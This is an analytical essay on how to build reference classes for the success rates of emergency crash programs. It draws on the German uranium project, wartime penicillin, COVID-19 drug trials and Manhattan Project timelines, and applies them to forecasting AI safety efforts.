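In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the historian Mark Walker essentially repeats the answer he first gave in 1995, that whether the German physicists tried to build atomic bombs "depends on the meaning of 'try'". In his account, the Nazi state did not try in the sense of making the enormous industrial effort that a bomb would obviously need, but the scientists did try in the sense of working as hard as possible with the people and materials available.

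In a summary for the Deutsches Museum, Walker writes that the project stayed small because Germany did not seem to need powerful new weapons while it was winning quickly, and because the Army judged, once the war turned, that uranium research could not affect the outcome. He considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. The German scientists had also advertised the military uses of their work. In one talk to political leaders, Heisenberg described uranium-235 and plutonium as explosives of unimaginable power, though he didn't promise them in time for the war.

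Popp and colleagues reply that Germany had no failed bomb program because it never started one. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum explaining how a uranium bomb would work. Popp and colleagues argue first that no scientist in Germany produced anything similar, so officials there had no basis for deciding to spend large sums.

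Their other main evidence is the Army's own review of the project in February 1942, which drew on about 140 secret reports. Plutonium was praised as an explosive in the introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters recorded no work on plutonium. Nor had anyone studied how fast neutrons affect uranium-235, which is what makes a bomb explode. The Army planned to consider an explosive only after it had a working reactor. Germany also lacked a suitable cyclotron, a particle accelerator that was then the only way to make plutonium for study. Popp and de Klerk report that Speer offered to build large ones in June 1942, and that Heisenberg declined, citing a lack of experience.

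German physicists kept publishing openly during the war, with about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays. Peierls followed these publications for the British in the first years of the war. Popp and colleagues quote his conclusion that "Germany had no crash program".

This evidence is strong on bomb design. Reed's 2025 review of Walker's book disputes Walker's statement that everyone in Britain and the United States also lacked a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942. By then, British and American reports had covered the amount of uranium needed, the expected yield and the danger of premature detonation. But the evidence doesn't show that the Germans had no military program. The Army had called the physicists together in 1939 to find out whether uranium could provide power or explosives.

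In 2023, Popp and de Klerk made the bolder claim that the scientists and even the Army had deliberately held back. Their most striking example is an experiment Harteck planned in the spring of 1940. He borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice as a moderator. By a recent calculation, he would have needed 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide to reach a chain reaction, but his colleagues sent him 185 kilograms. Later in the war, 370 tonnes of uranium oxide reached Germany from Belgium, and none of it went to the project. Popp and de Klerk think so many delays must have been part of a strategy.

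The delays are weak evidence that the physicists deliberately stalled, because rivalry and indifference would produce delays too. Karl Wirtz, who worked on the reactor piles, blamed weak leadership and the competition between Heisenberg and Diebner. Some of the evidence for deliberate stalling comes from what Heisenberg recalled after the war, when he had good reason to seem reluctant. In their 2026 paper with Reed, Popp and de Klerk are more careful, writing that "we will never know" why physicists in Germany showed so little interest in the bomb.

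### The Farm Hall recordings

In the summer of 1945, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. On August 6, the prisoners learned that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. He then tried to work out how much uranium-235 such a bomb would need and was far off, which Popp and de Klerk take as proof that he had never done the calculation. Walker gives the milder explanation that the news bulletins contained very little science and the prisoners badly wanted to believe that nobody had completely outdone them.

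The recordings are no clearer about intent. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn immediately replied that he didn't believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, said privately that this might be true for Weizsäcker, "but not for all of us". Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend putting 120,000 men on the job. All of them spoke in captivity, after they knew the outcome, and had reputations to protect. The Army's papers from 1939 to 1942 are better evidence of what the project was.

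Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, rejects the claim that Heisenberg tried to build a bomb for Hitler and failed. He argues that the government dropped the idea in 1942 because Heisenberg had found that a bomb would take too many years and too much industry. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for two decades and heard part of the story from him, so his account is not independent of Heisenberg, but its outline of events agrees with the other accounts.

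Whether to call the German uranium project a failure has long been disputed. A letter to *Physics Today*, *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German 'A-Bomb'*, attacked Walker for a 1990 article that, in the letter writer's view, denied the project had failed to develop atomic weapons. Reed's 2025 review includes the question of why the German program "failed so spectacularly". A year later, he co-wrote the paper saying that it had not failed, because it had never started. Both descriptions can be fair, since a project can fall far short of its rivals without ever having been a serious attempt at a bomb. But a forecaster would have to classify the project as a failed crash program under the first description and as no crash program under the second. Naylor, Martin and Staley (2024), in *Divergent Stories in the History of Physics*, expect that historians will never definitively settle why Hitler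 had no bomb.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that the German Army began to explore military uses of uranium in 1939, that the work stayed small, and that nobody ordered a bomb. They disagree mostly about what to call the project. An estimator doesn't need them to agree, because a rule for which programs to include can settle the question for the purpose of a count.

### Why a rule about size removes failures

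A crash program commits unusual resources, so the obvious rule is to include only large efforts. This rule would tend to exclude programs with poor early results, because sponsors usually enlarge a program only when its early results look good.

The American project was also small at first. As Reed's 2020 survey recounts, it began in March 1939 with $1,500 from the Navy for Fermi's research at Columbia, and later that year the War and Navy Departments added $6,000 for materials. In June 1941, officials approved $241,000 of the $583,000 the scientists' committee had requested. Between the fall of 1940 and Pearl Harbor, government research contracts came to about $300,000. That was about 750,000 marks at the exchange rate of the time, less than the German project spent in an average year.

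Reed's review describes the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as pivotal for both the United States and Germany, in opposite directions. In November 1941, an expert committee told the US government that an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years, and Roosevelt approved its recommendations. In December, the German Army demanded quick results and withdrew from the uranium project.

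Encouraging results then brought the Americans still more resources. In May 1942, Fermi tested a pile of the Pennsylvania graphite. A pile sustains a chain reaction when the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one is at least 1. From his measurements, Fermi estimated that a sufficiently large pile of that kind would reach 0.995. Park and colleagues call this the lucky break the physicists needed. The physicists could then get the highest wartime priority for their graphite orders, and the government took over the largest manufacturer's production within a week. A rule based on size would include the American project because of advances like this one, so it would partly select on the outcome.

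Suppose that 20 projects begin with small teams. After two years, their sponsors expand the five with the best results and abandon the other 15. If three of the five succeed, a researcher who counts every large program but no small ones will report a success rate of 60 percent, even though only 3 of the original 20 projects, or 15 percent, succeeded. A more thorough search wouldn't correct this, because the abandoned projects were never large enough to meet the researcher's definition.

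The 60 percent figure applies to a project that has just passed such a review, but it is probably too high for crunch-time safety work. An AI company that moved most of its AI labor to safety would do so because time was short, whether or not early alignment results were promising, so the work would be large without having passed a review. But 15 percent could be too low, because some of the 15 abandoned projects might have succeeded with full funding. If extra money does no harm and sponsors have some skill at picking projects, the success rate with all 20 projects fully funded would lie between 15 and 60 percent.

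The German project only partly illustrates this. It was small from the start, before any results could have discouraged anyone, and the Army left partly because the war was going badly.

### Three membership rules

A rule for what counts as a crash program could be based on intent, a formal decision, or the resources spent. Applying each rule to Japan as well as Germany helps show how the rules differ.

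Japan had two small wartime projects. In the Army's project, Ni-Go, the physicist Yoshio Nishina tried to separate uranium-235 in Tokyo by thermal diffusion, which Harteck had already abandoned in Germany. Air raids ended the work in the spring of 1945. A committee under Nishina told the Navy in 1943 that a bomb was possible in principle but that probably not even the United States could build one during the war. Another part of the Navy still funded the second project, F-Go, in which Bunsaku Arakatsu's group in Kyoto designed a centrifuge for separating uranium. Neither project produced any useful amount of enriched uranium.

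| Rule | German project | Japanese projects | American project in mid-1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: the people in charge were aiming for a bomb | Disputed | Counts | Unclear |
| Formal decision to investigate a bomb | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Formal decision to build a bomb | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count yet |
| Resources: at least 1,000 people | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count yet |

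A rule based on intent comes closest to what people mean by "trying", but it is the hardest to apply. Historians still disagree about what Heisenberg wanted, despite eighty years of argument and a set of secret recordings. American intentions in 1941 were not much clearer. That May, a committee led by the physicist Arthur Compton named three possible military uses of uranium and listed bombs last, after radioactive poisons and submarine engines. The German Army's list of future tasks in February 1942 also ended with explosives.

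Resources are much easier to measure. But any resource threshold high enough to exclude Germany and Japan would also exclude the American project as it stood in mid-1941, which qualifies only because of what happened later. The threshold is also arbitrary, so an estimator who already knows the outcomes could adjust it until the success rate looked right.

A formal decision has a date and usually a document, and the estimator can apply the test without knowing how the project ended. Requiring an order to build a bomb would exclude Germany and Japan, whose governments never gave one. It would also favor projects that already looked promising, much as selecting by size does, because governments order a weapon only after preliminary work has convinced them. An order to investigate comes before most of that filtering.

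The rule also has to specify the result that a project was trying to achieve. The German Army's stated first goal was a self-sustaining pile, so the German project is a clear failure in a reference class of wartime attempts to build a reactor, whatever one thinks about the bomb. Popp and de Klerk would object even to this, because the experiments had no control rods and nobody combined the available materials into one large pile. But the project still missed the Army's stated goal.

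For nuclear weapons, a workable rule would be to include every project in which a government at war, or preparing for one, formally assigned people and money to build a nuclear weapon or to find out how. This rule includes Germany from September 1939, the United States from October 1939, when Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and both Japanese projects. How much this changes the overall success rate depends on how many other national projects meet the same test. The rule is looser than the definition of a crash program because it doesn't require the effort to have become large. It is meant to identify potential crash programs as of the time before anyone knew which would grow.

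### What clinical trials do with dropouts

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. Suppose doctors assign 100 patients to an operation and 20 die while waiting for it. Of the 80 who have the operation, 72 are alive a year later. Surgeons who counted only those 80 would report a survival rate of 90 percent, but the rate for all 100 patients assigned to surgery is 72 percent. The 20 who died early were probably sicker than the rest, so leaving them out would make the operation look better than it should in any comparison with a group that took a drug instead.

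The usual safeguard is "intention to treat" analysis, which counts every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, even those who never received the treatment. For crash programs, the order to investigate is like the assignment, and the expansion to full size is like the treatment. The German project is like a patient who was assigned the treatment but never received it.

The parallel with clinical trials is limited because researchers register patients and assign them to groups at random, whereas governments choose which projects to begin and nobody keeps a register of them. Counting every project from its start includes the early failures, but the data are still observational.

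### The objection about half-hearted efforts

A loose inclusion rule could fill the reference class with half-hearted efforts. If a three-person group in Leipzig counts as a failed attempt, the success rate will fall, but a forecaster will learn little about what a determined government could do with 2 billion dollars. Popp and colleagues could fairly say that counting Germany as a failure confuses a scientific study with a weapons program.

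This is a good reason to record how far each project got. In the invented example, sponsors expanded five of 20 projects (25 percent), and three of those five succeeded (60 percent), for an overall success rate of 15 percent. A forecaster who is sure that a program will get full support can start from the 60 percent, keeping in mind that it comes from projects that had already shown promise. A forecaster who doubts that support will come, as Cotra does about safety work at AI companies, also needs to estimate the chance of expansion. That estimate should include the German and Japanese projects, because leaving them out would make expansion look more common than it was.

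Excluding projects for being half-hearted is also risky because people usually apply that label afterward. In the spring of 1941, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American military research, was receiving complaints that the uranium committee was too slow. In September 1942, the Army replaced the project's first commander for moving too slowly. If the American work had stopped at either point, historians might now describe it as a modest study that nobody took seriously.

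An estimator can still set a minimum if it applies to a project's first months and the eventual successes would also have met it. It could reasonably require an official in charge, a budget and at least one group at work. Harteck's letter of April 1939 would fail on its own, but the Army's project would pass, because by January 1940 it had its own office and control of half a physics institute in Berlin. A minimum budget of a million dollars would be unreasonable, since the American project didn't meet it in 1939 either.

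A loose rule has another drawback, because cheap failures leave few records. The German project is an exception only because an American intelligence mission captured about 400 of its secret reports. Lowering the threshold therefore brings in more failures, but more of the failures that qualify will also go undiscovered, so the success rate among known projects is still likely to be too high.

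## Finding the emergency drug programs that stalled

Most low-cost programs that fail leave few records, but emergency drug programs are a partial exception because governments sign contracts before a drug exists and researchers register trials before they know the results. A search that begins with those early records will find successes and failures in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

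### Start with records made before the outcome

The most useful records are contract lists, budgets, trial registries and announced targets. The estimator copies out every entry, looks up what happened to each one, and keeps those whose outcome can't be found. Suppose a list has 20 contracts, of which four produced a drug, nine clearly failed and seven have no known outcome. Dropping the seven gives a success rate of 31 percent (4 of 13). Keeping them gives a range from 20 percent, if all seven failed, to 55 percent, if all seven succeeded. The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range, because companies usually announce a drug that works.

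A budget can set a target that researchers can check later. ASPR (2026), the US agency that prepares for health emergencies, expected in its spending plan for 2025 to 2029 to move up to thirteen newly developed products into the national stockpile by fiscal year 2029. It acknowledged that the stockpile's budget had not kept pace with its costs, so some products might stall for lack of money even if they work.

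A contract's maximum value can be a misleading guide to how much was spent. GHTC (2026), a coalition that tracks global health research, followed up on a US award to Codagenix for a nasal COVID-19 vaccine. The contract allowed up to $389 million, but the coalition could trace only $10 million in public spending data and concluded that the project appeared to have ended in 2025. A search of press releases would have found the $389 million figure but no sign that the project had stalled.

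An archive's catalog can serve as a registry for older programs. The catalog entry for Science History Institute's *Meeting Held in Chicago, September 20, 1944, on Penicillin and Its Synthesis* (1944) lists nine scientists from four drug companies, plus a consultant. Companies were evidently still working together on synthetic penicillin that autumn, though most people who know about wartime penicillin have never heard of the attempt.

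### Penicillin from mold

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold was killing the bacteria on one of his culture plates. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey showed in 1940 that the active substance, penicillin, protected infected mice. British companies were unwilling to help make more of it, so in July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States.

The government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, already worked on fermentation. Mailer and Mason's *Penicillin* reports that growing penicillin mold in corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making corn starch, raised the yield tenfold. The laboratory also grew the mold throughout a tank of liquid instead of only on the surface, and in 1943 it found a much more productive strain on a cantaloupe. Drug companies had resisted investing, but Short's *Antibacterial Warfare* recounts that the high yields Peoria reported in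 December 1941 largely won them over. Merck was the first to commit.

In June 1942, there was enough American penicillin to treat ten patients, and by the end of the year there was enough for about a hundred. By D-Day, in June 1944, the armed forces had some 300 billion units. A single infection could need 2 million units or more, and at that dose the supply would treat at most 150,000 people. By the end of the war, 21 plants were making the drug. Mailer and Mason put US output at 1,633 billion units in 1944 and 7,952 billion in 1945.

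Their figure for 1943, 231 billion units, looks too high. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier. That implies only 0.4 billion in May 1943. To reach 231 billion for the year, the plants would have had to average more than 30 billion a month from June to December. Anyone who needs the 1943 total would have to consult the wartime production returns.

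### Penicillin from chemists

The other track aimed to make the drug from simple chemicals, without any mold. Short gives three reasons for trying this: the fermented product was full of impurities, yields were low and costs immense, and biochemists in both countries thought they could synthesize the drug in a practical amount of time. In 1941, Alfred Newton Richards, the head of the US government's medical research committee, had doubted that fermentation would ever pay.

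The main American contracts came in late 1943. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) reconstructs them from government and company papers. On November 17, Vannevar Bush invited three chemists to advise on which organizations should take part, and they reported two days later. The government contracted with eight drug companies, one working jointly with another firm, and with groups at Cornell and the University of Michigan. The companies worried that sharing results with competitors would expose them to antitrust prosecution, and officials had to find a way to protect them.

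John Sheehan, who worked on penicillin at Merck, later said that at least 1,000 chemists took part in the wartime effort. That would meet even the 1,000-person threshold that excluded the German uranium project. Mailer and Mason count 39 American laboratories and say all had begun work by 1941, but the date is doubtful. Merck, one of the most committed companies, still had reservations about synthesis in the fall of 1942, according to minutes Swann found.

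The chemists were trying to build a molecule without knowing its structure. In December 1943, Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* reported that synthesis was not yet possible for this reason. Late that year, the Oxford chemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain proposed that the molecule contained an unusual ring of four atoms, called a beta-lactam. Merck's chemists could not confirm this. X-ray studies at Oxford confirmed the ring in January 1945, more than a year after the contracts began.

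Meanwhile, chemists had made a little penicillin without being able to prove it. A Merck report of January 31, 1944, described combining two fragments of the molecule into a product that weakly killed bacteria. Oxford did much the same in March, but nobody could raise the yield. In April, a trade newspaper reported that Roger Adams, one of Bush's three advisers, had warned that synthesis was not "just around corner". By December 1945, there was still no practical process, and the US government had withdrawn its support.

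In 1946, Vincent du Vigneaud's group at Cornell proved that the synthetic material and natural penicillin were the same substance. They built radioactive sulfur into the synthetic material, mixed it with natural penicillin, and put the mixture through repeated purification and chemical changes. The radioactivity stayed with the natural drug at every step. They then isolated a pinch of brown crystals. Time reported that du Vigneaud did not claim the synthetic method could compete with producing penicillin from mold.

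Sheehan took up the problem again at MIT in 1948. He thought a rational synthesis was possible, but not by any technique then known. He had almost no competition for the next decade. In 1957, he and Kenneth Henery-Logan published the first complete synthesis of a penicillin by a planned route.

| | Fermentation | Chemical synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Start in the United States | July 1941 | Early research by 1942; main contracts in late 1943 |
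| Scale | 21 plants by the end of the war | At least 1,000 chemists in the US and Britain, by Sheehan's count |
| Wartime output | Thousands of billions of units | Traces |
| End | Became a permanent industry | US support withdrawn by December 1945 |

Swann wrote his article because almost all of the many histories of penicillin had neglected the attempt to synthesize it. A forecaster who relied on those histories would have learned about the 21 production plants but very little about the thousand chemists who worked on synthesis.

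### One success, or one success and one failure

Wartime penicillin has a success rate of 100 percent if an estimator counts programs, since there was one and it succeeded. The rate falls to 50 percent if the estimator counts tracks, since only one of the two succeeded.

The gap can be large in programs with many tracks. If each of k tracks has a chance q of succeeding, and the tracks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

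program success rate = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a program has four tracks, each with a 30 percent chance of success, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will succeed. A forecaster would be far too optimistic in applying the 76 percent to a single approach, and too pessimistic in applying the 30 percent to the whole program.

Tracks are rarely fully independent, so the true program rate is usually lower than the formula gives. The penicillin chemists needed natural penicillin to break down and study, so if fermentation had failed, synthesis would have suffered too. Two tracks in one program can also compete for equipment. MIT Technology Review mentions that the penicillin teams sometimes had to compete for it with Manhattan Project laboratories.

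The right unit to count depends on the forecast. To estimate whether a broad safety effort will produce at least one workable method, a forecaster needs the record of whole programs, preferably ones with a similar number of tracks. To estimate whether a particular method will be ready, the forecaster needs the record of individual tracks. In both cases, successes and failures have to be counted at the same level of detail. Counting each of the 39 laboratories as a failure but fermentation as a single success would give a success rate of 1 in 40. Counting each of the 21 fermentation plants as a success would give 21 in 60, or 35 percent. A workable rule is to count work as a separate track when it has its own technical approach, staff and contracts.

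### Four ways to fall short

Programs and tracks miss their goals in different ways. Some fail technically because the approach does not work with the knowledge and time available. In other cases, the sponsor cancels the work before anyone learns whether the approach works, or another solution overtakes it. Some projects succeed too late to help in the emergency.

| Ending | Success by the deadline? | Would the approach have worked with continued support? |
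|---|---|---|
| Failed technically | No | Not in the time available |
| Cancelled | No | Unknown |
| Overtaken by another solution | No for that track, though the program may have succeeded | Often unknown |
| Finished too late | No | Yes, but not in time |

A forecaster estimating the chance of success by a deadline, including the risk of cancellation, can count all four as failures. The distinctions matter if the forecaster expects the sponsor to stay committed. Cancellation is then a competing event, which prevents later success without showing whether the work would have succeeded if it had continued.

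In 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic viruses. According to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*, Moderna announced the decision together with positive interim results from an early trial of the bird flu vaccine. It would be wrong to record this case as a technical failure, but also wrong to record it as a near success, because many vaccines that do well in early trials fail in later ones.

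Some wartime penicillin programs also finished too late. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how researchers in the occupied Netherlands developed their own way of producing the drug and brought it to market in 1946, after the war had ended. This helped lower the drug's price. Information about the Dutch work became available only in this century, so a search in 1990 would probably have missed it. In Germany, the Hoechst works started on penicillin in 1942 and had very small amounts fit for injection by October 1944.

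The synthesis track is harder to classify. Mailer and Mason say that it failed, but they also report that most chemists gave up after the war because they thought synthesis was too difficult or unnecessary. If it was too difficult, the track was a technical failure, but if it was unnecessary, another solution had overtaken it. The slow progress while support lasted favors technical failure. So does Sheehan's view that no existing technique could have synthesized penicillin, although he had some interest in making the problem sound hard. An estimator can record the ending as technical failure and note that plentiful mold penicillin removed the reason to continue.

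### What happened to the COVID-19 drug trials

Operation Warp Speed is famous for its vaccines, but it also worked on treatments and diagnostic tests. The treatments team looked for drugs to attack the virus and drugs to manage its complications. Its record was much more mixed than the vaccine team's, and people who cite Warp Speed as a model rarely mention it.

According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), the team and its partners concluded that very few early trials could have given doctors a usable answer, and that many duplicated each other or followed weak leads. By the time larger and better trials were ready, most of them had fewer patients and clinical staff to draw on. Warp Speed had helped vaccine companies combine trial phases, but drug developers lacked similar support, and many drugs got stuck between the first small safety trials and the larger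 ones.

Janet Woodcock, who led the treatments team and later ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said the agency's scientists had looked at trial arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment) around the world and expected only about 6 percent to yield "actionable data". Her remarks were reported in Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. Many trials did not assign patients at random, and many were too small. When she and her colleague Kevin Bugin published the analysis in 2021, they put the share of arms that were both randomized and large enough at about 5 percent. Woodcock's separate 2021 article, *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress*, added that enrollment was often slow despite millions of infections, because most trials could recruit only at traditional research sites.

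Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) reached a much higher figure in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* They followed all 500 eligible trials on a US registry that had started in the first half of 2020, each for six months. They checked whether each trial avoided repeating an earlier one, had a sound design, and was recruiting patients on schedule. Of the 194 trials they could judge on all three criteria, 29.9 percent met them all. Trials with an industry sponsor did better (52 percent) than the rest (23 percent).

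The two figures differ mainly because the tests differ. Hutchinson and colleagues required a sound trial to be double-blinded, meaning neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug, but they did not check whether its planned size was large enough to detect a realistic benefit. A small, careful trial could therefore pass their test and fail the FDA's, and a large, unblinded trial could do the reverse. RECOVERY, a huge British trial that produced some of the most important results of the pandemic, would have failed their test because it was not blinded.

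Their estimate of how many trials were repeats depended just as much on the definition. Only 4.1 percent of trials repeated an earlier one in every respect, including the outcome measured, but 82 percent resembled an earlier trial when the researchers ignored differences in the comparison group and the outcome. An estimator coding failed crash programs will face similar choices and should try more than one definition to see how much the result changes.

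An uninformative trial is a failure of the research effort, but it doesn't show whether the drug works. Sacks, North and colleagues (2021) studied 200 randomized US treatment trials. The late-stage ones typically had less than a 25 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Combining the trials of each class of treatment into one would have raised that chance above 98 percent. The country had enough willing patients to get the answers but spread them over too many studies.

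Many registered trials had also not finished, or even begun recruiting, months later. *External control arms* describes a survey of 516 randomized trials registered in the first hundred days of 2020. By mid-October, 30 percent had not begun recruiting and only 10 percent had reported results. *Clinical trial research on COVID-19 in Germany* reports that 14 of the 65 trials registered there in 2020 were complete by April 2021, and that the trials had recruited 13 percent of their planned German patients.

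*Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest count. One database held records of 8,165 randomized trials in February 2022, and 1,405 of them (17 percent) had reported results. A second database, which counted records differently, gave 31 percent. Some of the remaining trials were still running, so they were not all failures. Others had run out of patients to enroll when the outbreak subsided. A trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in Wuhan, for example, stopped with 237 of its planned 453 patients because the city had brought the virus under control.

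### Which COVID-19 treatments worked

Glasziou and colleagues list the treatments that Australia's national evidence taskforce recommended, and those it recommended against, in February 2022. The taskforce had good trial evidence on both groups.

| Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|
| Corticosteroids, including dexamethasone | Hydroxychloroquine, alone or with azithromycin |
| Other drugs that calm the immune system, such as tocilizumab | Azithromycin |
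| Budesonide (an inhaled steroid) | Aspirin |
| Remdesivir | Colchicine |
| Nirmatrelvir with ritonavir (Paxlovid) | Lopinavir-ritonavir |
| Molnupiravir | Interferon beta-1a, alone or with lopinavir-ritonavir |
| Three antibody treatments | Convalescent plasma |

The taskforce's own list had nine entries on each side, but it included only treatments that somebody had tested well enough to judge. Inferring from it that half of all COVID-19 treatments worked would repeat the survivor's error. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* reviewed 16 trials designed to test several treatments under one plan. Even the two most productive, RECOVERY and an international trial called REMAP-CAP, each had three positive results and six negative ones. They tested some of the same drugs, so adding their results together would count some treatments twice.

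Some entries are also hard to label. One large trial found that remdesivir sped up recovery, while another, run by the World Health Organization, found no effect on deaths or time in the hospital. Several of the antibody treatments stopped working as the virus changed.

The clearest early success was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. RECOVERY researchers announced in June 2020 that the drug reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen, and Glasziou and colleagues estimate that the early result saved between half a million and two million lives. The antiviral pills developed for the pandemic came into use about a year and a half later. For a forecaster interested in periods of a few months, testing something that already exists and inventing something new probably belong in separate reference classes.

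### The Antiviral Program for Pandemics

In June 2021, the US government announced the Antiviral Program for Pandemics, with $3.2 billion to develop drugs against COVID-19 and against viruses that might cause future pandemics. Part of the money was for testing and manufacturing drugs already well advanced, and up to $1.2 billion was for new centers that would discover drugs from scratch. In May 2022, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded about $577 million to nine of these centers.

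The centers lost their funding in March 2025. The NIH wrote in an internal document that the end of the pandemic "provides cause to terminate COVID-related grant funds", according to The New York Times' *HHS scraps studies of vaccines and treatments for future pandemics* (2025). The newspaper pointed out that the nine centers were also working on other viruses with pandemic potential. Their awards had lasted less than three years, a short time to take a new drug from discovery to approval.

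The discovery track therefore belongs among the cancelled cases. Its record is weak evidence about whether the centers would have found useful drugs, and no evidence about the money spent on more advanced drugs. The cancellation is still evidence about how sponsors behave. Like the German Army in 1941, the US government cut its support once the work no longer seemed to serve the emergency that had justified it, even though the scientific goal had not changed.

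The government has since returned to the same goal on a smaller scale. ASPR's *BARDA Launches $100 Million Prize Competition to Spur Innovation* (2026) announced a contest in February 2026 for drugs that work against whole families of viruses. In August, ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) named nine first-stage winners and raised the total to $150 million, about a twentieth of the 2021 program's budget. These winners are not the nine former centers. The contest is a new attempt with its own start date, and treating it as a continuation of the 2021 program would hide that program's cancellation. Its outcome is unknown because it is still running.

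### The AIDS vaccine promised for 1986

On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years". The first American trial in volunteers began in 1987. More than forty years after the announcement, no HIV vaccine has reached the market.

People often remember Heckler's forecast as a promise of a finished vaccine within two years, which would make it wildly wrong. The milestone she actually forecast came about a year late. Later retellings tend to make a failed forecast more dramatic, which is a good reason to take an announced target from the original statement.

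The search for an HIV vaccine fits none of the four endings because it is still going on, so a forecaster has to keep it in the sample as a censored case. Effective drug combinations, available from 1996, made HIV treatable where people could get them. This relieved much of the emergency, but work on a vaccine continued. With penicillin, by contrast, a good supply of the fermented drug left little reason to pursue a synthetic version.

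A hopeful statement is also weaker evidence of an attempt than a contract is. To count the vaccine effort as a crash program that began in 1984, an estimator would need to find out how many staff and how much money the government committed at the time. If the commitment was small, the case is better used to judge official forecasts than crash programs.

### Success rates for vaccines and anti-infective drugs

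Commercial trial databases allow a broader count. In *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* (2020), Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong traced 2,544 vaccine programs and 6,829 programs for other drugs against infections in trial records from 2000 to early January 2020. Each program is one product aimed at one disease, so it is closer to a track than to a whole crash program.

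| Sponsor | Vaccines that reached approval | Other anti-infective drugs that reached approval |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 39.6% | 16.3% |
| Other sponsors | 6.8% | 8.2% |

The figures for other sponsors may be low partly because universities and public agencies often hand promising products to companies. The results also varied greatly by disease. Companies had won at least one vaccine approval in only 12 of the 27 disease categories they had tried. In a newer analysis by the trade group BIO, covering 2011 to 2020, 13 percent of infectious-disease programs that entered human trials won approval.

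Applying these rates to a crash program requires two adjustments. The rates start from the first trial in people, so they leave out every candidate that failed in the laboratory. The attempts by Oxford and Merck chemists to synthesize penicillin would not appear in such a count. The rates also give the chance of approval at any time, which is higher than the chance of approval by a deadline.

The record for outbreaks looks much worse. Lo, Siah and Wong found only 45 non-vaccine drug programs against four viruses behind recent outbreaks (SARS, MERS, Ebola and Zika), and none had led to an approval. If each had had the 16.3 percent chance of approval typical of industry, and all had finished, the chance of seeing no approvals would have been about 1 in 3,000. So either drugs for outbreaks are less likely to succeed, or many of the 45 programs had stopped early or were still in progress. The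 second possibility explains at least part of the result. The data ended in January 2020, and by the end of that year the FDA had approved two antibody treatments for Ebola that had already been in trials in January.

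## Setting the start and end of the window

Two accounts of the same crash program can differ by years about how long it took if they use different start and end events. Blank (2023) writes in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* that the United States went from atomic theory and laboratory experiments to nuclear weapons in "a remarkable 3 years". Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives six and a half years, counted from the discovery of fission. Neither has the dates wrong, but a forecaster who wants to know what people could achieve in twelve months needs one way of counting that also works for programs that failed.

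### The Manhattan Project: one year or nearly seven

The project tested its first bomb, a plutonium one, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Several earlier events could count as the start of the window. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, is the source for the dates below.

| Start of the clock | Date | Time to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
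| The first US government committee on uranium meets | October 21, 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| Roosevelt approves production of a bomb | January 19, 1942 | 3 years 6 months |
| The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | August 13, 1942 | 2 years 11 months |
| Roosevelt approves detailed plans for factories and weapons | December 28, 1942 | 2 years 7 months |
| The Los Alamos laboratory reorganizes around a new bomb design | July 1944 | 1 year |

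Even the decision to build has more than one possible date. In October 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development. He gave his "OK" in a short handwritten note in January 1942, then approved pilot plants in June and the detailed plans at the end of December. Gosling and the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* both treat the January note as the approval to produce a bomb. Counting from the December approval instead would make the program look 11 months faster. The National Park Service gives the project's official dates as June 1942 to August 1947, but August 1947 is when the organization ended, two years after the bombs were dropped.

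The one-year figure in the last row covers only the time from July 1944, when the scientists gave up on a gun-type plutonium bomb and concentrated on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium, to the test of an implosion bomb a year later. By July 1944, though, Los Alamos had been designing bombs for 15 months, and 45,000 people were living in the construction camp for the plutonium factory in Washington State.

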